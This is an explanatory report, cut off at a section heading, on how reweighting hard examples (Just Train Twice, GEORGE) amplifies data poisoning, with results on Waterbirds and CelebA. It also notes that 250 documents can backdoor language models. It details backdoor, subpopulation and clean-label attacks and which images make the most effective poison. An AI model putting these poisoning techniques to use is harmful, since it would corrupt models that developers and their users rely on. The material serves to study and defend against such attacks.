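# Data poisoning attacks that exploit extra weight on hard examples

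## What is data poisoning, and why do some training methods give hard examples extra weight?

Some methods for training machine-learning models give extra weight to the examples that a model gets wrong, which can make a weak data poisoning attack very successful. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked an image classifier trained with such a method. The attack worked on 97.7% of test images when they did not change the method, and on 0.3% when they kept the attacker's examples out of the set that received extra weight.

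A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label. Data poisoning means adding or altering some of those examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The damage happens before anyone uses the model, unlike in attacks that disguise the inputs to a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

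### What a poisoning attacker can do

Attackers can poison training data because developers collect it from sources they do not control. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work which found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large index of images on the web, by buying expired domains that the index still pointed to. An attacker may need even less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At least for language models, the poison rate (the poisoned share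 of the training set, before any weighting or selection) is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger, and the number of poisoned examples matters too. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues mostly used rates of 1% and 2%. A rate of 1% is about 48 images in one of their two image datasets and about 1,600 in the other.

The attacker is often weak in other respects. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can add points to the training set but cannot see the data already in it, read the model's parameters or alter the inputs that people later give to the model. This attacker does have similar data from another source, knows the loss function (the formula that scores how badly a prediction fits its label) and has enough computing power to train a comparable model. These abilities do not include control over the training procedure,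 so if a poisoned example ends up counting fifty times, the developer's own method gave it that weight.

Attackers also have different goals. An availability attack makes the model worse overall, and NIST points out that the developer can usually see this in the ordinary performance figures. The attacks that matter more here leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds.

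A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a particular trigger. For example, the attacker might add photographs of landbirds with a small white square in one corner to the training data, all labeled "waterbird". The trained classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly but calls a landbird with a white square a waterbird. The attacker must be able to put the square on the picture at test time. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measure the attack success rate as the percentage of test images that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it.

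A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify particular inputs, which the attacker chooses in advance and does not alter. For example, the attacker might try to make the model classify five specific photographs of landbirds as waterbirds by changing only other pictures in the training set. The attack's success rate is the percentage of chosen inputs that the model misclassifies, so with five inputs, the result of a single run can only be a multiple of 20%.

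A subpopulation attack targets a whole kind of input, such as photographs of gulls, including ones not yet taken. An attacker can do this by adding pictures of gulls labeled "landbird" to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 126 poisoned points to produce a 74% error rate on one subpopulation, while accuracy on everything else stayed close to that of a clean model. The success rate for this attack is the relative fall in accuracy on the chosen group, compared with a model trained without the poisoned data.

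The attacker may also choose whether to mislabel the poison. Dirty-label poison has a wrong label, like the landbird with the white square that the attacker calls a waterbird. Clean-label poison has a correct label and a subtly altered input, such as a photograph of a duck on grass, still labelled "waterbird", whose pixels have been changed too slightly to notice. Sometimes the attacker has to use clean-label poison because someone else controls the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, but they are hard to spot by eye. Han and colleagues report a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered inputs and unaltered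 labels.

They also note that a model with a backdoor, or with a single targeted error, looks normal if you check only its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also hides another kind of failure that occurs without an attacker, and that failure led researchers to give extra weight to hard examples.

### How a model can fail a group and keep a high average

Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to make its average loss as small as possible, with equal weight on every example. Split the training set into groups, where group g has n_g of the n examples and an average loss of L_g, and the quantity that training minimises becomes

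average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g

A group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight in the total loss. The model can do very badly on that group while barely raising the total, particularly if a shortcut works well on all the other examples but fails on that group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set the tasks for two image datasets often used in research on this problem, Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Among its 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 images show waterbirds on land. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces with 162,770 training images. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender complicates it because only 1,387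 of the images, about 0.9%, show blond men.

Each combination of class and attribute, such as waterbirds on land or blond men, counts as one group, so each dataset has four. A minority group has far fewer training examples than the average group. The average is about 1,200 images in Waterbirds and 40,700 in CelebA. Waterbirds on land and blond men are clear minority groups, and landbirds on water, which make up just under 4% of Waterbirds, are a milder case.

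Water behind a bird is an easy clue to learn, and it is usually right. Researchers call such a clue a spurious correlation because it holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training produced classifiers that averaged 97.3% test accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The average can stay high because a 40% error rate on a group that makes up 1.2% of the data lowers it by about half a point.

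Those networks had nearly memorised their training images, including at least 99.9% of those in the worst group, so their weakness on that group appeared only on new images. Networks restrained from memorising also got many minority examples wrong in the training set itself. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ordinary training still classified 97.6% of all the Waterbirds training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group's training images was 7.1% on Waterbirds and 14.2% on CelebA. A developer can see these errors without knowing which groups exist.

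### Difficulty as a stand-in for group labels

If the developer does know the groups, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average. In the comparison that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, carried out, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Ordinary training reached 72.6% and 47.2%. (These baselines are higher than the 60.0% and 41.1% above because Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method, ordinary training included, to do as well as possible on the worst group.)

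But group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and developers often have none. Labelling can be expensive. To label the groups in a collection of online comments, someone has to read each comment and record every demographic identity it mentions. Labelling can also threaten privacy. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, observes that age, gender and race are often sensitive personal information, and that collecting and storing them exposes people to leaks. Where group labels do exist, they may be incomplete or unreliable, a problem that Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) try to address in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. And a developer who has never noticed that background predicts bird type won't think to label backgrounds.

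So researchers turned to difficulty, which they could measure without group labels. A hard example is one that a model misclassifies, learns late or fits with high loss. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a deliberately limited model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. On clean data, the method raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, and over four datasets it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best on each dataset.

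Liu and colleagues then checked the selected examples against the true group labels, which the method had not used during training. The errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land and 94.7% of the blond men. The enrichment factor is a group's share of the selected examples divided by its share of the whole training set. The table lists each group's size, along with its enrichment factor and its accuracy under ordinary training, both from Liu and colleagues. The sizes come from Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, who counted the groups after adding 1% poison, so the sizes sum to about 99% for each dataset.

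| Group | Share of training set | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Enrichment among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 15.92 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 6.97 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 22.0% | 96.3% | 2.40 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 72.0% | 99.3% | 0.02 |
| CelebA: blond man | 0.9% | 47.2% | 10.44 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 14.1% | 89.1% | 5.42 |
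| CelebA: non-blond man | 40.1% | 99.3% | 0.32 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 44.0% | 95.1% | 0.01 |

Difficulty can serve as a stand-in for group membership because the examples a model gets wrong broadly over-represent the groups that ordinary training serves worst. The match is rough, though. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up only 19.1% of the images selected for extra weight, so about four out of five came from other groups. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the errors included 67.1% of the worst group, but that group still made up only 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the data.

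On clean data this roughness does little harm. When Liu and colleagues replaced every selected Waterbirds image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered far more than the individual images. Some of the apparent false alarms were also useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the selected set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, probably because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the data. All of this assumes that the hard examples are genuine and that the developer wants the model to get them right.

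The stand-in also still requires some group labels. The developer has to decide how long to train the first model and how much weight to add, and Liu and colleagues chose these settings using a small validation set (examples held back from training) that had group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than their figures for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the method did as well with 119 labelled validation images as with the full validation set.

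Just Train Twice belongs to one of several families of methods that give hard examples more influence, some of which have nothing to do with minority groups:

- Two-stage reweighting uses the errors of a first model, or the groups it appears to have found, to set the weights for a second round of training.
- Loss-weighted objectives update the weights as training proceeds, so that the examples with the highest current loss count most.
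- Boosting builds a sequence of simple models, each with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.
- Fairness-weighted federated learning trains one shared model across many devices or institutions, which keep their own data, and gives more influence to participants whose loss is high.
- Selection of uncertain or difficult data changes which examples enter training at all, for instance by sending the inputs that a model is least sure about to human annotators first.

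## How does extra weight on hard examples strengthen poisoned data?

Two-stage reweighting strengthens poison because its first stage picks out poisoned examples along with the minority examples, and its second stage trains the final model to fit both. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested two such methods, Just Train Twice and GEORGE. Their main attack was a dirty-label backdoor like the white-square example above. On Waterbirds, they poisoned pictures of landbirds on land, labelling them "waterbird". On CelebA, they put the square on photographs of non-blond men and labelled them "blond". Judged only by label and background, a poisoned landbird looks like a waterbird on land, the smallest group in the dataset. The poisoned men look like blond men in the same way.

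### Just Train Twice

The method has four steps:

1. Train a first model, the identification model, by ordinary training, but keep it weak.
2. Compare its prediction with the label on every training example, and collect the errors.
3. Build a new training set that contains each error λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set, again by ordinary training.

The final model therefore minimises

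λ × (sum of the losses on the errors) + (sum of the losses on all other examples)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 100 for Waterbirds and λ = 50 for CelebA, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used the same values.

The first model has to be weak because a strong one would fit every training example and leave no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues weakened it by heavily penalizing large parameters and stopping training early, after 60 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds and after one on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the final model did well on the worst group when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and less well with far fewer or far more epochs.

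Step 2 picks up the poison because it counts any mismatch between the model's prediction and the recorded label as an error, and in a dirty-label attack the attacker supplied that label. When the weak model correctly predicts "landbird" for a picture of a landbird on land, step 2 counts an error because the attacker's label is different. Step 3 then puts a hundred copies of the picture, including the square, into the new training set. To reduce its loss on those copies, the final model must find a feature that distinguishes them from the thousands of clean landbirds, and they all share the square.

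Clean-label poison is selected for a different reason. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made theirs by altering pictures of waterbirds on land. The weak model misclassifies most pictures in that group even when they are unaltered, so the altered ones are selected along with the rest.

Once an example is in the error set, it stays there. Liu and colleagues tried updating the set during the second stage, so that examples the final model had learned would drop out. When they did this every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 86.7% for the fixed set. The fixed set helps minority groups, but it also lets a poisoned picture keep its hundredfold weight after the model has learned the trigger.

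### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method for classes that contain unlabelled subclasses. It gives the example of a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but did much worse on patients without a chest drain. Diagnosis mattered most for these patients, since a drain is the usual treatment.

GEORGE also starts by training an ordinary model, but it guesses the hidden groups by clustering examples instead of collecting errors. It takes the numbers that the network computes for each example just before its final output, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and sorts the examples of each class into clusters with similar numbers. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering techniques often missed small clusters, which frequently correspond to rare subclasses that the model handles badly. So they wrote a procedure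 that splits the data more finely and keeps small clusters only if they look real.

The second stage applies group DRO to the clusters. To minimise the worst group's loss, Sagawa and colleagues wrote an algorithm that keeps a weight q for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes an example from some group g and makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss), after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1

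parameters ← parameters − step size × q_g × gradient of the loss

The constant η controls how quickly the weights change, and its default value is 0.01. Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, and the loss stays at 2.0 on the first and 0.1 on the second. After a hundred updates for each group, the first has a weight of about 0.87 and the second about 0.13. In practice, the loss on the first group falls as the model learns it, and the weights shift again.

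Group DRO also gives more weight to each example in a small group. It uses the average loss in each group, so at equal group weights, one example in a cluster of 100 counts ten times as much as one in a cluster of 1,000. On four image tasks, GEORGE cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%.

Poison affects GEORGE through its clustering step. Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model does worse on one subclass than on another in the same class, the two must lie partly apart in its internal representation, and that a larger difference in performance makes them easier to separate. The same reasoning applies to poison. The network represents landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds much like other landbirds, so they lie far from the typical waterbird. Waterbirds on land are also unusual for their class. When Panaitescu-Liess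 and colleagues let GEORGE choose the number of clusters automatically, it still produced a small cluster that consisted mostly of poison and waterbirds on land. Group DRO then gives that cluster more weight for as long as its loss is high, and the poison helps to keep it high.

### Why a small amount of poison is hard to learn

All this depends on the first model failing to fit the poison. On Waterbirds, there are about 48 poisoned pictures and roughly 3,500 clean pictures of landbirds on land, a ratio of about 1 to 72. The two kinds of picture are alike apart from the white square, but training on the clean ones pushes the model towards answering "landbird" and training on the poisoned ones pushes it away from that answer. To fit both, the model would have to learn an exception for pictures with a white square, which would help with only 1% of the data. A model with a heavy penalty on large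 parameters and limited training time does better, on average, by getting that 1% wrong. It gets waterbirds on land wrong for much the same reason. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that poison can be as hard to learn as a minority group when the attacker can add only a few examples. They also prove, under some assumptions, that a threshold on the loss will usually fail to distinguish the two.

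Researchers had already found a version of this problem without an attacker. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, point out that a high loss can mean that an example belongs to a minority group or just that someone mislabelled it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they found that wrong labels on 10% of the data were enough to impair methods that rely on high loss. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) makes the same criticism of Just Train Twice and supports it with tests on the same two datasets. Dirty-label poison is also mislabelled data, but unlike random mistakes, which have no common pattern, the poisoned pictures all teach the model the same rule.

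Models learn heavy poisoning quickly, by contrast. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks. The loss on the poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few epochs, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. They explain that a trigger which always comes with the same label is a much simpler pattern than the ones that distinguish real classes. When they compared poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for one of the attacks, the loss fell faster at the higher rates. Some defences use this difference in loss to find the poison. One described in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) starts from the half of the training set with the lowest loss, because that half contains a larger share of the poison.

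*BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same result for most attacks, including the link with the poison rate. The exceptions involve BadNets, an early attack that stamps a fixed pattern, like the white square, on the image. In some of those cases, the loss was no lower on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones.

But poison can be easy to learn even at a low poison rate. With 1% poison, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.5% for BadNets under ordinary training, and four of the six attacks they tried at 0.5% came close to 100%. The training procedure probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues started with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.1 and used a penalty of 0.0001 on large parameters. On Waterbirds, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used a learning rate ten thousand times smaller (0.00001) and a penalty ten thousand times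 larger (1.0). *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also found that some training settings produce models that are accurate on clean data and resist backdoors. The two studies' datasets and networks differ too, so comparing them can't isolate one cause, but it suggests that poison is hard for the first model to learn partly because the developer deliberately made that model weak.

### How much of the poison was selected

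Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured what percentage of each group ended up in the set to be upweighted, which is the set of errors for Just Train Twice and the smallest cluster for GEORGE. The poison rate was 2% for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the others, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poison | Smallest group | Landbirds on water | Large groups |
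|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | Dirty-label backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | – | 9.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Dirty-label backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Clean-label targeted | 100.0% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Dirty-label backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | – | 12.5% |

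The smallest group is blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. There is no figure for landbirds on water under GEORGE because GEORGE clusters each class separately and all the poison is in the waterbird class.

In every row, the method selected a slightly larger share of the poison than of the group it was supposed to help. The gap is only three to five points, and in the clean-label row it is smaller than the variation between runs. Landbirds on water are more than three times as common as waterbirds on land, and the first model learned most of them, so the method selected fewer than 40% of them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran Just Train Twice on three versions of Spawrious, another benchmark for spurious correlations, and it selected 97.4% to 100% of the poison.

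### Methods that look for disagreement

Other methods find minority examples without using the loss directly. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that these should have the same weakness, but this is an argument and they did not run the methods on poisoned data. They discuss three kinds of disagreement:

- Dropout disagreement: the developer runs each example through the model several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and gives more weight to examples on which the answers differ.
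- Ensemble disagreement: the developer trains several models and gives more weight to examples on which they disagree.
- Early-stopping disagreement: the developer compares a fully trained model with a copy that stopped early, and gives more weight to examples that the two classify differently.

Their reasoning is that models disagree on examples they are uncertain about, that such examples are often hard to learn, and that a small amount of poison is hard to learn too. They add that earlier research found strong correlations between different measures of difficulty.

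This is plausible, but less convincing for some methods than for others. Just Train Twice compares a prediction with the label, while disagreement compares predictions with each other and ignores the label. If every model in an ensemble confidently calls a landbird with a poisoned label a landbird, the picture has a high loss but causes no disagreement. Oh and colleagues therefore select examples by uncertainty, to avoid amplifying wrong labels. For a linear model in a simplified setting, they prove that the most uncertain examples are no more likely than average to be mislabelled, whereas examples with a high loss are. They also warn that a real network can become uncertain about mislabelled examples while it is memorising them, so the proof doesn't settle what would happen in practice.

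The argument is strongest for early-stopping disagreement. A model that stopped early would classify the poisoned picture as a landbird. If the fully trained model has memorised the poison, it would predict "waterbird", and the method would select the picture. For dropout and ensembles, someone would have to measure how much of the poison the methods select.

### How 1% of the data becomes about a tenth of the training

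The calculations below are this report's own estimates of how much influence the poison has in the second stage of Just Train Twice. They are based on the selection rates and group sizes that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give for the dirty-label backdoor.

Among 1,000 CelebA training images with 1% poison, ten are poisoned, nine show blond men and 981 belong to the large groups. The first stage selects practically all of the poisoned images and the blond men, plus 9.8% of the large groups, or about 96 images, for a total of roughly 115. With 50 copies of each, these become 5,750 images, and the 885 that were not selected bring the total to about 6,635. The ten poisoned images account for 500 of those, so their share rises from 1% to 7.5%.

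The general formula is

effective share = (λ × selected poison + unselected poison) / (λ × all selected examples + all unselected examples)

On Waterbirds, the first stage selects fewer images from the large groups, and λ is 100. The effective share comes to about 11%.

| | CelebA (λ = 50) | Waterbirds (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Poison in the original training set | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Images selected, of the whole training set | 11.5% | 8.2% |
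| Poison among the selected images | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Poison in the effective training set | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Smallest group in the effective training set | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Poison in the effective training set if none of it is selected | 0.16% | 0.12% |

The enrichment factor for the poison is therefore about 8.7 on CelebA and 12 on Waterbirds. However large λ becomes, the effective share can't exceed the poison's share of the selected images, because the clean images in the selected set are repeated just as often. On CelebA, about 84% of the selected images come from the large groups, and these false positives dilute the poison. If the first stage selected nothing from the large groups but still selected the poison, the effective share would rise from 7.5% to about 26%. So a more accurate search for minority examples would help the attacker, unless it also left out more of the poison.

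The last row of the table matters when comparing the 97.7% and 0.3% attack success rates on CelebA. The experiment that produced the 0.3% kept one copy of each poisoned image but still included 50 copies of everything else the first stage had selected. This reduced the poison to about 0.16% of the effective training set, below the original 1%. The poison's share therefore differs by a factor of about 46 between the two experiments, and the 0.3% does not show how well the attack would work under ordinary training.

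An effective share of 7.5% or 11% is close to the 10% at which Li and colleagues saw models learn triggers within a few epochs. Just Train Twice selects the poison because it is too rare for the weak model to learn, then makes it common enough for the final model to learn easily. However, copies are not equivalent to new images, since a hundred copies of one landbird show the model the square on only one bird.

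The attack's success rate was 97.7% on CelebA but only 20.4% on Waterbirds, where it should have worked better if only the effective share mattered. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that CelebA is easier to poison because it is larger and more varied, and at the same 1% poisoning rate it contains more than 30 times as many different poisoned images.

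## When does the attack's success rate jump from near zero to above 97 percent?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested five main settings, and the attack's success rate passed 97% in only one, a dirty-label backdoor on CelebA with Just Train Twice as the training method. In the other four, it was between 15.8% and 31.4%. The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time, and several changes raised the backdoor's success rate on Waterbirds to around 60% or 70%.

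### Three versions of each method

To measure how much the extra weight helps the attacker, they trained three versions of each method on poisoned data, and ran each version three times:

- **Unmodified:** the method runs as published and gives extra weight to whatever it selects.
- **Poison excluded:** the researchers take every poisoned example out of the selected set. The poison stays in the training data at its original weight.
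- **Poison forced in:** the researchers put every poisoned example into the selected set, including any that the method missed.

The table gives the average success rate for each version, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The poison rate was 2% for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the others.

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poison excluded | Unmodified | Poison forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
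| Just Train Twice, CelebA | Dirty-label backdoor | 0.3 ± 0.0% | 97.7 ± 0.1% | 97.7 ± 0.1% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Dirty-label backdoor | 0.5 ± 0.3% | 20.4 ± 5.9% | 20.9 ± 7.9% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Dirty-label backdoor | 0.4 ± 0.0% | 15.8 ± 3.9% | 16.5 ± 2.9% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.8 ± 1.3% | 31.4 ± 6.0% | 24.0 ± 3.3% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Clean-label targeted | 13.3 ± 11.5% | 20.0 ± 0.0% | 20.0 ± 0.0% |

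Forcing the methods to select the poison changed little, because the unmodified methods had already selected at least 98% of it. In the subpopulation row, the forced version did worse than the unmodified one, although it gave extra weight to slightly more poison. This is probably chance, since each result is an average of only three runs. A seven-point gap between two Waterbirds results may also be due to chance.

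The CelebA backdoor was also the hardest to notice. The unmodified method had a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% and an average accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 79.2% and 83.6% when the researchers excluded the poison. A developer who checked both figures would have seen nothing wrong. The weaker attacks on Waterbirds were easier to notice. The backdoor lowered average accuracy from 91.0% to 86.7% under Just Train Twice and from 93.1% to 79.4% under GEORGE, and the subpopulation attack lowered it from 90.8% to 66.0%.

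The 97.7% success rate can't be a share of the whole CelebA test set, since the model classified only 82.6% of that set correctly without the trigger. It is presumably a share of those correctly classified images, or of the images from the group the attacker poisoned.

The clean-label result is the weakest evidence in the table. The attack used gradient matching, which alters the pixels of the poison images so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying the chosen targets. Each run had five targets, so 20.0% means one target in each of the three runs, and 13.3% means one target in two of the runs and none in the third, a difference of one photograph. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 targets, the success rate was 8.6% for the unmodified method and 5.6% with the poison excluded. But they counted every misclassified target as a success,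 and even a model trained on clean data misclassifies some images. The unmodified models got 11.2% of the whole test set wrong. Unless the researchers chose only targets that a clean model gets right, an error rate of 8.6% on the targets doesn't show that the attack worked.

Five targets are also too few because some are much easier to attack than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Photographs that a clean model had classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. Their average success rate was as low as 47.28% for some target classes,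 compared with 93.83% for photographs that the clean model often got wrong. Xu and colleagues left out backdoors because they expect a backdoor's difficulty to depend largely on the trigger.

### Comparison with ordinary training

The near-zero results don't show how well the attacks would work under ordinary training, because excluding poisoned examples from the selected set also makes them rarer than they were in the original data.

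Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran ordinary training on the same poisoned data for one attack, a subpopulation attack on CelebA at seven poison rates. The attack's success rate is the relative drop in accuracy on the target group.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Success, ordinary training | Success, Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
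|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 81 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 81.7% |
| 0.1% | 163 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.2% | 326 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.3% | 488 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 42.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.5% | 814 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 1,628 | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 3,255 | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

Under ordinary training, the attack failed at every poisoning rate tested. The attacker mislabels photographs from a large group, and both non-blond groups have more than 65,000 photographs, so correct labels far outnumber even 3,255 false ones. Just Train Twice removes much of the protection that this majority of correct labels provides.

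This comparison is the best evidence that the extra weight itself makes an attack succeed. At 0.5% poison, Just Train Twice still helped the developer by doubling worst-group accuracy, and the target group lost only 6.3% of its accuracy to the attack. At 2%, almost all of the benefit was gone. The target group had probably become the worst group by then, since losing 46.8% of its accuracy would take a group from about 91% to about 48%.

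The researchers gave no standard deviations for these figures, and they did not test the backdoor under ordinary training, which would be the most important comparison. Li and colleagues found that a model can learn a similar trigger from 1% poison under ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The same might happen on CelebA without a heavy penalty or an early stop to restrain the model.

They also compared ordinary training with AFR (automatic feature reweighting), a 2023 method that retrains only a network's last layer, with more weight on the examples that an ordinary model predicts poorly. At 1% poison, a subpopulation attack succeeded 14.4% of the time with AFR and 5.3% with ordinary training. At 0.5% poison, the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. The table's caption names the dataset as CelebA, but the text names it as MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. The text is more likely to be right, because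 ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68% to 70% in this test and never more than 47.2% in the CelebA table above. In either case, the extra weight helped the attacker much less than it did with Just Train Twice.

The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and mainly tests two methods from 2020 and 2021. A limited search found no independent replication on those methods or on newer ones.

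### More poison

On Waterbirds, the researchers varied the poison rate of the backdoor and kept everything else in Just Train Twice the same.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Success, poison excluded | Success, unmodified | Average accuracy, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 19 | 0.3% | 3.5 ± 1.7% | 89.1% |
| 0.6% | 29 | 0.5% | 9.6 ± 1.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.8% | 38 | 0.5% | 16.8 ± 5.4% | 87.7% |
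| 1% | 48 | 0.5% | 20.4 ± 5.9% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 96 | 0.6% | 59.8 ± 45.9% | 66.0% |

Between 0.4% and 1% poison, the success rate climbs steadily, without a sudden jump. At 2%, the three runs vary so much that their average doesn't represent any of them. For the mean to be 59.8% and the standard deviation 45.9 points, one run's success rate must be between about 7% and 10%, and the other two between about 70% and 100%. So the jump in this setting happened between runs with the same amount of poison, with the attack nearly failing in one and mostly working in the other two.

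Several other Waterbirds settings had spreads of 25 points or more, and in all of them the final model also did poorly on its ordinary task, with a worst-group accuracy of 65.3% or less. The attack's results were more consistent against GEORGE, where its success rate rose from 15.8% at 1% poison to 52.5% at 2%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

### Which pictures the attacker poisons

The attacker in these experiments knows which groups are easiest to learn and makes the poison from them. To test how much this matters, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues built the CelebA backdoor from each of the four groups in turn.

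| Group the attacker starts from | Average loss without poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Non-blond women | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.1% |

A loss of 0.07 means the model gives the correct label a probability of roughly 93%, and a loss of 1.90 means roughly 15%. In a task with two classes, the false label gets the rest. The weak first model therefore gives the false label "blond" a very low probability for a non-blond man, but it would predict "not blond" for most blond men, so falsely labeling them "not blond" produces few errors to select. This would explain why the attack failed, but the researchers did not report how much of the poison made from blond men was selected.

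Easy pictures therefore make the best poison for this kind of training. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that easy pictures make the worst targets. Easy pictures are difficult to target because the attacker has to overturn a confident prediction without changing the picture. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to the picture at test time, and the mislabelled copy is selected during training because the model is confident about the unmarked picture.

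An attacker who knows nothing about the groups does almost as well. When the researchers simulated an attacker who picks pictures at random from a whole class, the success rate was 90.7% with poison from the non-blond class and 97.3% with poison from the blond class. Random picks come mostly from large groups, and the only CelebA group whose pictures are useless as poison is also the smallest: blond men, who make up about 6% of the blond class.

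Success rates on CelebA also varied. They were above 97% when the poison was only non-blond men or only non-blond women, but 90.7% when it was a random mixture of the two. Forcing all of the mixed poison into the selected set gave 98.3%, so the method had probably missed some of it.

### Settings that the developer chooses

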